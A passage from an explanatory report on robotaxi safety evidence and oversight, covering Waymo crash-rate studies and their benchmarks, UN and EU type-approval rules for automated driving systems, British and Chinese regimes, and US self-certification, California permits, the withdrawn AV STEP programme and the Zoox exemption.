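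Koopman also worries that robotaxis create risk for others by stopping in the road or braking for no reason. The studies include crashes in which someone hits a stopped Waymo, and the IIHS figures don't suggest that this happens to Waymos more often than to human drivers. But Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which its car made no contact. If a Waymo brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the company may have to report the crash to NHTSA, but the published rate won't include it. Waymo excludes these crashes because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison consistent, but it only partly addresses Koopman's concern.

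### Which roads and which people?

Waymo's cars drive in different conditions from the average human driver. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slow streets might make Waymo look safer than it is, especially in injury comparisons. Other conditions might have the opposite effect: 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and robotaxis spend much of their time in crowded city centres. Nobody has the data on human mileage needed to separate these effects.

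Correcting for the mix of cities barely changes the published figure. If people had driven Waymo's miles at the usual human crash rate in each of the four cities, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67% fewer.

Crash rates can vary a great deal within a city. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes an automated fleet that began testing in parts of San Francisco with fewer crashes than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved into busier areas, and the human crash rate for the places it drove was more than 30% above the average. Waymo adjusts its own benchmark for these differences by street area. IIHS didn't, and its San Francisco comparison includes Oakland and other surrounding places.

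The estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human benchmark. Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, and IIHS uses 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, which raises its benchmark by nearly half. Most of the rest presumably reflects differences in geography. Waymo's method is probably more accurate for the streets its cars use, but its crash rate is also lower than IIHS's human rate. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in the city, counting every alleged injury. That is 47% below IIHS's benchmark, compared with the 90% reduction Waymo reports using its own.

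The average human driver is also a low bar in some respects. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating it doesn't make a system "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would be a more demanding comparison, but police records don't show how many miles people drive sober. Such drivers would need a crash rate below a third of the average to match Waymo's in the IIHS study. The larger claims study included a tougher comparison, with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than they did.

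Koopman's complaint about human data from the Covid years applies less to this study, because Teoh and colleagues got the same overall result when they repeated their analysis without 2021. They were more concerned about 2024, when the official estimate of miles driven in Phoenix fell by almost a fifth while the number of crashes barely changed. That raised the human crash rate and made Waymo look better by comparison. If the human rate is calculated with 2023 mileage, Waymo's 2024 crash rate in Phoenix is 79% below it instead of 83%.

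### New software, other companies and new cities

These studies combine results from many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo argues that its fleet has grown so fast that most of the miles are recent. That is true of the IIHS study, where 80% of the miles come from 2024. But the same growth means the study is already old, since more than four-fifths of Waymo's driverless miles to June 2026 came after the study period ended, including about 100 million in the first half of 2026.

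The size of Waymo's fleet makes it easier to catch a bad update. The fleet covers nearly 17 million miles a month, which would produce about 21 police-reportable crashes at the rate IIHS found for Waymo. If new software doubled that rate, the increase to about 43 crashes a month would be hard to miss. An increase in deaths could go unnoticed for much longer, because even at the human rate the fleet would be involved in only one fatal crash every two or three months. Catching either increase also requires someone to be checking the records. IIHS published its results a year and a half after its data ended, and its researchers call reading each account by hand "unsustainable" as fleets grow.

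The rate also depends on the remote agents. If Waymo assigned each agent more cars, the old figures might no longer apply, even with the same software.

None of this evidence applies to other companies. Cruise and Waymo both ran Level 4 services in San Francisco under the same state rules, yet in the 2024 comparison one did better than the human benchmark and the other did worse. The claim that driverless cars are safer than people was therefore doubtful even when there were only two large fleets to check.

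Jang's study can include companies that don't publish mileage because it compares the mix of crash types. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were hit, whereas for human drivers the two are equal by definition. But a company could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still have far too many of them. Waymo also accounts for at least 79% of the driverless crashes Jang compared, so the results are mostly about Waymo.

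On Waymo's figures, Austin now has 21.1 million driverless miles and 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. This largely settles whether the system has fewer injury crashes than human drivers there, which two crashes were too few to show. The reduction ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. This is decent evidence that the system copes with a change of city, at least among places with little snow. It is much weaker evidence of how the system performs on freeways, where Waymo still has too few miles for a comparison, or in a northern winter.

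### The number only Waymo supplies

IIHS could not have calculated crash rates without Waymo's mileage data. Scanlon and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, know of no other company that has released both mileage and crash data in enough detail, and they urge other companies to do so. A developer with a poor record has a strong reason to withhold these data, so outside researchers may be unable to evaluate the companies that most need scrutiny.

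IIHS wants NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice from May, turned down requests to add mileage to the current order. The agency said it uses the order as an early-warning system for defects and can ask for mileage when it investigates a company. It also rejected independent verification of the reports, saying this would delay them, though it does compare them with police reports and news stories.

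The agency may be changing its position. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, and Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reports that the agency will consider requiring companies to disclose fleet sizes and miles travelled as part of the proposal. If the final rule includes mileage, IIHS could repeat its study for every robotaxi company in the country, even without the companies' consent.

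## What must a system pass where approval comes first?

Type approval takes place before a vehicle is sold or used, whereas crash studies can begin only after the cars are on the road. Approval examiners can also demand documents and vehicles that outside researchers rarely get. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for examining an automated driving system (ADS) in this way. The rules involve an official examiner at every stage from design to road use, though the manufacturer still supplies most of the evidence.

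### One set of requirements, two legal forms

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted on June 24 for two texts that share a technical core. They differ considerably in legal force, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, though UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents them as a single framework.

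| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | The EU, Japan, South Korea | The United States, China, Canada |
| Legal force | Binds the countries that apply it, which accept each other's approvals | A template that each country may turn into national law |
| Who reviews the safety case | The approval authority | An assessor, depending on national law |
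| Position in late 2026 | Not yet in force | Waiting for national rules |

UN Regulation 185 will become law at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) notified the members on July 30, giving them six months to object. The Global Technical Regulation has no set date for taking effect. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a member that decides it can't must explain why in writing.

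The official guidance on applying both texts may arrive later than the Regulation itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date for the guidance, so the first authorities to receive applications may have to work from a draft. Many older rules also need amending because they assume that a vehicle has a driver. By June 2026 experts had submitted 92 amendments to 88 existing UN Regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

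### An application, step by step

A European company that wants approval for a driverless taxi under UN Regulation 185 applies to an approval authority, the government body that grants or refuses approval. The authority can do all the examination itself or give some of the work to a technical service, a testing organisation it has designated. TÜV SÜD, which audited Waymo and Gatik under contract, also works as a technical service.

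| Step | What the manufacturer controls | What the authority or its technical service does |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management audit | Its procedures and records | Checks that the procedures exist and that staff follow them |
| Safety case | The claims, the argument and most of the evidence | Looks for gaps and unsupported claims |
| Simulation | The simulator, the scenarios and the results | Checks whether the simulator is a credible match for reality |
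| Track tests | The vehicle and its own earlier tests | Can run tests to confirm the company's results |
| Road tests | The vehicle and its own driving logs | Can observe the vehicle in real traffic |
| In-service monitoring | Most of the data from the fleet | Reviews reports and can demand action |

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. This suits automated driving, where nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. It also makes approval depend heavily on the examiner's judgement.

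The safety management system is how the company finds hazards, approves changes and deals with incidents. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft rules also called for periodic independent audits by people inside and outside the company. These audits have the same weakness as the ones at Waymo, which is that they don't test the car.

The safety case must cover the car itself. The draft required the company to show that its system drives "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver." The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objects that the text provides no way to measure that level.

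The alliance is right about this, and the choice of human driver for comparison could decide whether an application succeeds. Nobody knows the real crash rate for careful drivers, but suppose it is two police-reported crashes per million miles and the average driver's is four. A robotaxi with three would be safer than average but would still fall short of the UN standard. It might pass under the EU's current rules, which define unreasonable risk by comparison with a manually driven vehicle in a similar service.

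The alliance would prefer measurable targets for particular scenarios. Examiners could apply these more consistently, but developers could also tune their cars to them, as carmakers did with Euro NCAP's old braking tests.

### Checking the simulator

A company may run millions of simulated miles to support its safety case, and the examiner can't repeat them all. The examiner can check the simulator, for example by asking the company to run the same cut-in on a track and in the simulator. If the real car needs 30 metres to stop and the simulated one needs 24, the simulator will miss some crashes.

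The draft rules on simulation are so detailed that they cover the qualifications of individual staff. The alliance calls this extremely prescriptive. Its objection is reasonable for the qualifications, since a well-qualified team can still build a poor model of pedestrians. But some check is clearly necessary. The Michigan group published two crash rates for Autoware that differ by more than a quarter, and an examiner who saw only one would have no reason to ask about the difference.

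The alliance also complains that the rules never define when a company has done enough validation. That leaves companies unsure what to budget for and may lead two authorities to set different thresholds for the same car.

### A parking test with a movable target

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lists official track tests for automated valet parking, a service in which a car drives itself through a car park at no more than 30 km/h and parks. In one test, testers place a small object in the car's path in up to eight locations, such as behind a curve or just past the top of a ramp, and the car has to stop. In others, something crosses in front of the car, or another vehicle claims the right of way.

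The manufacturer selects the scenarios relevant to its car parks. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios. This division of work is sensible because the manufacturer knows its system best and the authority makes the final decision.

The small-object test is weak because the manufacturer specifies the object. The regulation defines this "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a company's sensors reliably detect a child one metre tall but miss a crawling toddler, the company could name the one-metre child, and the car would pass the listed test. The regulation separately requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, so an authority could still refuse approval, but only if someone thinks to test with a smaller dummy. The regulation allows the authority to require such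 a test.

### How much a road test can show

A road test lets examiners watch the complete car in unscripted traffic. It is a good way to expose awkward behaviour, such as hesitating at every junction, but it can't measure rare failures well.

If the examiners ride for 500 miles without a crash, the rule of three says the result is still compatible with a rate of up to six crashes per 1,000 miles. Even a car that crashed as often as Autoware did in simulation, about three times per 1,000 miles, would have a 22% chance of completing the drive without a crash. Approval therefore has to rest mainly on the company's own evidence, with the road test as a check for obvious problems.

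### After the first passengers

Once the taxi is in service, the manufacturer has to monitor it and report what it finds. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, says the draft rules include three kinds of report: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on serious events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

The alliance considers the reporting thresholds too low. One is whether anyone needed medical attention, which the alliance says could include a person who gets a bandage at a pharmacy. Another is whether the car had to be towed, and a robotaxi may need a tow after a minor knock to a sensor. These complaints about workload are reasonable, but outside researchers can deal with too many reports more easily than too few, because they can discard the trivial ones, as IIHS did with hundreds of American records.

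The vehicle must also carry a recorder for safety-related data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A May 2026 proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require the recorder to keep images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. A car at 30 mph covers about 94 metres in seven seconds, so the images should usually show whether a pedestrian was visible before the car braked, but they may not show why the car chose a bad lane half a minute earlier.

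### Refusing and withdrawing approval

An authority can refuse an application or ask for more evidence, so manufacturers have a stronger reason to answer its questions than a hired auditor's. UN Regulations normally allow the authority to withdraw an approval if the vehicles no longer conform to it. A country that finds such a fault in vehicles approved elsewhere must inform the authority that granted the approval. The 1958 treaty also lets that country ban the vehicles from sale and use until the manufacturer fixes them.

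Withdrawing an approval may not stop taxis already carrying passengers. Whether they stop can depend on national traffic law, or on whether someone can switch off the driving software remotely. A British paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, calls this "remote termination" and lists it with remote assistance and remote driving among the terms that the rules still need to define.

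In a second paper, Britain and its approval authority, the VCA, consider letting a supplier get approval for an ADS separately from any car. One thorough audit could then serve several carmakers. But the supplier might withhold information from them, and it would be unclear who was legally responsible if a car crashed with an approved but badly installed ADS.

### What UN Regulations 155 and 156 add

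The same taxi needs cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation 155. The authority first audits how the manufacturer manages cyber threats and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The manufacturer then presents its risk assessment for the vehicle, and the authority or its technical service tests a sample of the defences the manufacturer has documented. This check is much narrower than a red team's. The manufacturer must also report at least once a year on the attacks it has detected and how well its defences are working.

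UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its update process and has to work out whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If an update does, the manufacturer must return to the authority before releasing it. EU rules for driverless vehicles attach an identification number to the approved software, so an inspector can compare the version in a car with the version on the certificate. The number won't help if the manufacturer wrongly decides that a change is too small to matter.

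Machine learning makes that decision harder. A UN document on AI in vehicles, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, treats every retrained model as a new version of the system. The manufacturer has to validate it again, submit it for reassessment and release it under UN Regulation 156. A car may not keep learning by itself after it is sold.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a lighter approach, in which authorities would audit how a company manages its training data, model development and testing instead of re-approving model updates. This is appealing because a company that has just found a dangerous fault shouldn't have to wait months to repair it. But an audit of the company's process would probably miss unexpected side effects of retraining, which repeating the old tests on the new version might catch. As a compromise, the company could release urgent repairs quickly, and the authority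 could rerun a random sample of earlier tests soon afterwards.

### The EU's limited fleets

The EU has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that work in a predefined area or on a fixed route, as well as valet parking. Approval authorities or their technical services assess these vehicles. Level 3 cars, which may hand control back to a driver, are approved under separate UN rules.

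Until March 2026, all these vehicles came under a small-series scheme that limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year across the EU. The Commission has now made unlimited numbers possible for valet parking, but the limit still applies to robotaxis.

The limit works as an extended trial. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 75 million miles. Human drivers would have about 112 injury crashes over that distance at the crash rates in the IIHS study, so a year of monitoring could show whether the robotaxis injured people much more or much less often. It would show very little about deaths, since human drivers would average fewer than one even at the American rate. Raising the limit in stages as evidence comes in would be a good use of the scheme, provided that authorities receive mileage data as well as crash reports.

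Even with EU approval, a company may need a separate permit in each member state where it wants to run a taxi service, because member states still control traffic and local transport. The Council of the European Union's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in June that more than ten countries were about to sign a declaration on closer cooperation. They hope to recognise each other's approvals and coordinate permits for shared test areas. For now, a city or country can use its local permit to ask about anything the approval missed, such as how the taxis behave around its trams.

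### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers." The government authorises each vehicle and makes a named company responsible for how it drives. It can fine that company, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

The Act goes further than ordinary type approval by creating official inspectors who investigate crashes and other incidents to reduce future risk, not to assign blame, much as countries investigate air accidents. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish its conclusions. Much of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the Department for Transport moved the first commercial pilots forward to spring 2026 and set a target of the second half of 2027 for implementing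 the full Act, so the inspectors' powers remain largely untried.

China began with a pilot programme, launched in late 2023, in which a carmaker drafts a plan for tests and a safety assessment, and two ministries must confirm it. The carmaker then carries out the tests under the supervision of local officials, and a technical institution working for the industry ministry evaluates the plan, the tests and the results. In December 2025 the ministry gave its first Level 3 approvals to a Changan model, limited to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and an Arcfox model, limited to 80 km/h on certain roads in Beijing.

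China's next step is a compulsory national standard, GB 44721-2026, published on July 30. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The standard's rules for emergencies show that extra detail. If the driver of a Level 3 car ignores a request to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its own lane only if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The driver then can't use the system again until the vehicle is restarted. Testers can check each of these requirements on a track much more easily than they can check a phrase like "competent and careful."

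| | Who tests | Main evidence | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Manufacturer, then the approval authority or technical service | Company documents, simulation, track and road tests | Refusal or withdrawal; registration limit; local permits |
| Britain, under the full Act | Depends partly on regulations still to come | Safety principles; incident investigations; national monitoring | Fines; suspension or withdrawal of authorisation |
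| China's pilots | Carmaker, under official supervision | A test plan that ministries confirm and a technical institution reviews | Limits on roads and speeds; exclusion from the pilot |

### Who pays the examiner?

A manufacturer normally chooses and pays its technical service. It may also choose which country's authority to approach, and the other countries that apply the Regulation then accept the result. This gives technical services and authorities a reason to be quick and easy to work with, and perhaps to avoid being the strictest in Europe.

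In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, European authorities had approved diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced emissions only while the test was running. Researchers outside the approval system helped expose the problem by measuring emissions on American roads. Such deliberate cheating may be rare, but driving software tuned to an official test could also perform better on the track than on the road without anyone intending it.

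The EU rewrote its approval law in 2018, partly in response. Technical services must be free from financial pressure that could affect their judgement, and authorities must reassess them periodically. The Commission can test vehicles itself and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. Member states must also check vehicles already on the market, at least one for every 40,000 newly registered. A year's full quota of 1,500 robotaxis would add less than a twentieth of one check to that minimum. Authorities choose which vehicles to check, though, and a new robotaxi would be a good candidate.

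These safeguards make a technical service more independent than a firm that a developer hires for a voluntary audit. The developer may pay in both cases, but a technical service answers to an authority that can revoke its designation, and the developer can't simply withhold a bad report. Technical services would be more independent still if the manufacturer paid a standard fee to the authority, which then picked the technical service.

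### Few experts and mostly company data

Examiners need technical expertise as well as independence. The alliance argues that third-party testers may lack the technical capacity to assess an ADS across the full range of complex situations. Its members would benefit from lighter outside testing, but the concern is fair, because the people who can analyze a large driving model are mostly the ones automated driving companies want to hire.

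In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements on the competence of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that they apply only to the authority that grants it. Under mutual recognition, then, not every country needs a team of machine learning specialists. But if the authority that grants approval misses a fault in a robotaxi, no other authority has to look for it.

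The examiners also lack a complete set of instructions. A British paper from September 2026 compares what UN Regulation 185 requires of a system with what it instructs assessors to check. It found that some requirements have no specific assessment and that some assessments don't correspond to any requirement. A manufacturer could break an unassessed requirement, and no step of the approval is designed to detect it.

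In October, Japan asked for a discussion of whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need their own rules, because examiners can't easily see why such a model made a decision or reproduce the decision after a crash. If a car with an older design hit a pedestrian, an assessor could ask whether it failed to detect her or detected her and planned badly. With a single model, there may be no clear answer, so the assessor has to rely more on tests of the whole car.

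Manufacturers and technical services will help to settle these questions. Canada, France and Japan chair the UN's new workshop on implementing the rules, while the carmakers' international association and the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, provide its secretariat. Participants send their questions and agenda items to these two associations, which know the subject well but also have a commercial interest in how strict the answers are.

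Consumer Reports, commenting on how the United States might use the UN text, warned against safety cases that work as "unreviewed self-attestations." Type approval avoids that because someone outside the company reviews the case and can reject it. The public gets an independent judgement, but the evidence being judged is mostly the company's own. An authority could strengthen that judgement by choosing some scenarios after the software is final, running them on its own simulator, and asking for the raw logs from a few dates it picks at random. It could do all this without repeating the company's whole test programme.

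### What monitoring still lacks

CERTAIN, an EU-funded research project, is working on how to keep assessing automated vehicles after approval. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such assessment as "conceptual, not yet operational." Europe's regular roadworthiness inspections were not designed for it. An inspector can find worn brakes or a broken lamp but cannot tell whether a software update has made the car slower to detect cyclists.

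The project has written requirements, based partly on what carmakers and approval authorities said they need, for a system that would collect and report data from vehicles in use. To run it, authorities would have to agree on what to measure. Crashes are the clearest measure, but crash data builds up slowly, so researchers are looking for warning signs that appear more often.

In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of several such indicators on recorded human driving from the United States, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead performed best, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This means the indicator would rate a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

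That result would be less useful in practice than it sounds. If the scores for crashes and for normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the crashes would also flag 20% of the normal driving. No authority could investigate so many flags one by one. An authority could still watch whether the share of driving flagged rises after a software update, and ask the company to explain if it does.

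An indicator that works for human drivers may also mislead when the driver is a computer. Autoware would score highly on following distance because it leaves very long gaps, despite its poor record with pedestrians. An authority would need several indicators, including some for pedestrian safety, and would have to check each against crashes involving automated cars.

Somebody also has to receive the data, decide when a change is worrying and order the company to act. If a French authority approved a robotaxi that starts braking late in Germany after an update from a Swedish software supplier, at least three organisations could reasonably assume that detecting the problem was another's responsibility. CERTAIN is preparing a report, unfinished as of April 2026, that proposes how to divide these responsibilities and gives first ideas for including automated systems in roadworthiness inspections.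 The UN group responsible for the next phase of the rules put in-service monitoring on the agenda for its first meeting, in The Hague from December 7 to 11.

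## How does the United States oversee systems without prior approval?

In the United States, a carmaker declares that its own vehicle meets the federal safety standards and then puts it on the market, a process called self-certification. NHTSA can check the vehicle afterwards, but it doesn't approve the design first. None of the standards covers how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives, so federal law lets a company start a robotaxi service without showing any official that its cars can handle traffic. Outside checks come mainly from state permits, the terms NHTSA sets for unusual vehicles, and investigations once the cars are on the road.

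### Standards for brakes but not for driving

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lamps and airbags. A robotaxi converted from an ordinary car keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors, so it can meet all of these standards. According to NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), such a vehicle can generally use an automated driving system without the agency's approval.

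The brake standard requires a foot pedal, so a robotaxi designed without pedals does not meet it. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds of exemption that the robotaxi's maker can request.

| Route to the road | Vehicles it suits | What NHTSA decides beforehand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Those that meet every applicable standard | Nothing | The company must recall vehicles that turn out not to comply |
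| Special exemption | Non-compliant vehicles for research, demonstrations and similar uses | Terms, in a letter to the applicant | No commercial service |
| General exemption | Non-compliant vehicles for sale or commercial service | Whether the vehicle meets a legal ground for exemption, after public comment | Usually 2,500 vehicles a year for two years |

NHTSA can act against dangerous driving even without a standard for good driving. Federal law requires a recall for any defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, and NHTSA counts automation that breaks traffic laws as a possible defect. Investigators can demand data from the company. Once a company decides its vehicles have a safety defect, it has five working days to tell NHTSA, and it must repair them for free. For a robotaxi, the repair is usually a software update. NHTSA can order a recall, but companies nearly always start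 one themselves, often after investigators start asking questions.

NHTSA gets many of its leads from the crash reports that companies must file. It received reports of 517 alleged ADS crashes between mid-June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, its follow-up on reports filed under the latest rules, which also cover driver assistance, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. Crash reporting helps NHTSA find faults, but these figures don't show how many it misses.

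Members of the public can also ask for an investigation. In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA about Tesla robotaxis that allegedly speed in active school zones, and supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records that the agency opened a review on October 9, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. By law, the agency has 120 days from the petition to grant or deny it, until about January 21, 2027. Few other methods of outside evaluation cost so little, but this one works only for faults that a bystander can film.

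### California's permits

States control traffic law, vehicle registration and insurance. Where a federal standard exists, a state can't set a different one for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance. There is no federal standard for automated driving, so states have been free to make their own rules, and their approaches differ widely. In Arizona, companies only need to notify the state's transport department before testing, according to Phelps Dunbar's *NHTSA Proposes New Rule for Notice and Comment*. Florida sets basic safety and insurance requirements and limits manufacturers' liability.

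California requires separate permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, when the public can use the cars. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which decides whether it may charge fares.

To deploy, a company must describe its operational design domain (ODD), carry $5 million of insurance or an equivalent, and give police and fire services a plan for dealing with its cars. It must also certify that the cars meet the federal standards and can obey traffic law. The DMV reviews the application but doesn't run a driving test, so most of the evidence comes from the company, as it does under type approval.

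The DMV can still set tight limits. It approved a Mercedes Level 3 system only on highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph, and excluded heavy rain, construction zones and flooded roads. These limits also give investigators clear rules to enforce if a car operates outside them.

In 2025 the DMV drafted new rules that would require at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for cars. This would exclude companies that had barely tested, but it is a weak test of safety. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash is consistent with a rate of up to 60 crashes per million miles, nearly 15 times the human rate in the IIHS study.

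Police in California previously had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Since July 2026, state law has allowed officers to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. These notices give the state a record of traffic violations that doesn't depend on a crash or on the company's own account.

### What AV STEP's assessors would have examined

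In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, NHTSA proposed the ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP), a voluntary national programme that would have brought in outside assessors. Companies with trained drivers supervising their cars would have entered at Step 1, and those without at Step 2, where the assessor could not rely on a human to make up for the system's weaknesses.

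Each applicant would have had to submit an independent assessment.

| Part of the assessment | What the assessor would have judged |
|---|---|
| Industry standards | Which standards are relevant; whether the company meets each one fully, partly or not at all; whether its reasons for any gaps are sound |
| Safety case | Whether the evidence supports the claims; whether the case deals properly with hazards, likely crashes, traffic law and remote assistance; whether simulators and other software tools are accurate |
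| Safety management | Whether managers encourage staff to report problems; whether workers have enough rest, resources and authority; how long the company takes to clear a stopped car |
| Policies and capabilities | How the company works with police, fire services and residents; how it trains staff; whether the cars record enough data |

This goes further than the audits that Waymo and Gatik announced. An assessor of the left-turning car would have had to decide whether 2,000 simulated conflicts were enough to support the claim about surprises and whether the simulator was accurate, not just confirm that the company had a procedure for simulation. The assessor could also have looked at how many cars each remote agent handles.

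In a summary report, the assessor would have listed the materials reviewed, the basis for each finding, and every concern and recommendation. The assessor would also have stated which changes to the system would make the findings out of date, and whether the company had refused access to anything. The company would then have had to explain how it responded to each recommendation.

### Rules against shopping for a friendly assessor

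NHTSA wanted the CVs of the main people involved, their relevant accreditations and the policies they worked under. Three conflicts of interest would have disqualified an assessment:

- A party with a financial interest in the application owned or controlled the assessor.
- The assessor had a financial interest in such a party, beyond a trivial or well-diversified holding.
- The assessor's fee depended on the outcome.

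A company's internal audit team would therefore not have qualified, although UL 4600 allows an employee to be the assessor. An assessor who had helped to design the product or develop the project could have remained in the role, but the applicant would have had to disclose the connection. Einride, for example, would probably have had to disclose its connection to RISE, which worked with the company for years before auditing its trucks.

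Applicants would also have had to disclose any other independent assessments they had started on the same subjects, so NHTSA would have known if a company had dismissed one firm halfway through an unfavourable review and hired another. The rule would have addressed a serious weakness of voluntary audits, where the public hears only about the successful ones.

The developer would still have chosen and paid the assessor, so these would have been contracted evaluations. But NHTSA would have read the report alongside the rest of the application, and a good assessment would not have guaranteed admission. Admission also would not have meant that the agency considered the system safe.

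NHTSA planned to publish much of the information it received, including a summary of each ODD and the dates an application reached each stage of review. Participants would also have filed quarterly reports on matters such as fleet size and miles travelled, according to the National Law Review, and NHTSA would have published some of what they reported. If NHTSA had published the mileage, researchers could have calculated crash rates for every company in the programme, not only for Waymo.

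### Why NHTSA dropped it

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026, without ever running the programme. It had hoped to oversee a large share of automated driving, but withdrew mainly because the industry's comments suggested that very few companies would join. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes concerns about the independent assessors and disagreement over how the programme should fit with state rules. Some companies wanted a single federal system, while other commenters preferred to leave oversight to the states.

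The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' group, predicted that the reporting burden would outweigh the benefits for most applicants. It argued that NHTSA would learn more from a programme that collected less data from more companies (Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2025). The ACES Mobility Coalition, another industry group, saw no meaningful safety benefit. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be mandatory, arguing that unproven technology should not be on unpredictable public roads.

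A company whose cars already met the federal standards could operate without AV STEP, so joining would have brought it an audit and extra reports in return for little more than public trust. Companies with the weakest safety cases would have had the least reason to apply. Both the industry and the National Safety Council had identified this flaw. The industry proposed reducing the program's demands, while the Council proposed making participation mandatory. Only mandatory participation would have brought in a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny.

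The AV STEP proposal had one stronger attraction, a new route to exemptions for vehicles without pedals. That route became less attractive in 2025, when NHTSA made its existing exemptions quicker and easier to get. The agency then cited those improvements as another reason to withdraw the proposal.

### Up to 2,500 Zoox robotaxis a year

Five weeks later, NHTSA granted Amazon-owned Zoox the first exemption for a commercial robotaxi service using vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. The vehicles have a top speed of 75 mph. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 of them a year until July 31, 2028, which would let its fleet grow almost fifty-fold from the 105 vehicles it had at the time.

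The exemption covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, windscreen wipers and rear visibility. To grant it, NHTSA (2026) had to find that the vehicle's overall safety was at least equal to that of a vehicle that complies with every standard. This comparison leaves out how well the vehicle drives, because a compliant car can legally have any driving software, good or bad, and so sets no minimum for Zoox to match. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), the agency wrote that when deciding on exemptions it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance." It could compare the Zoox's stopping distance with that of a car with a brake pedal, but it couldn't require the Zoox to be better than other cars at detecting when to stop.

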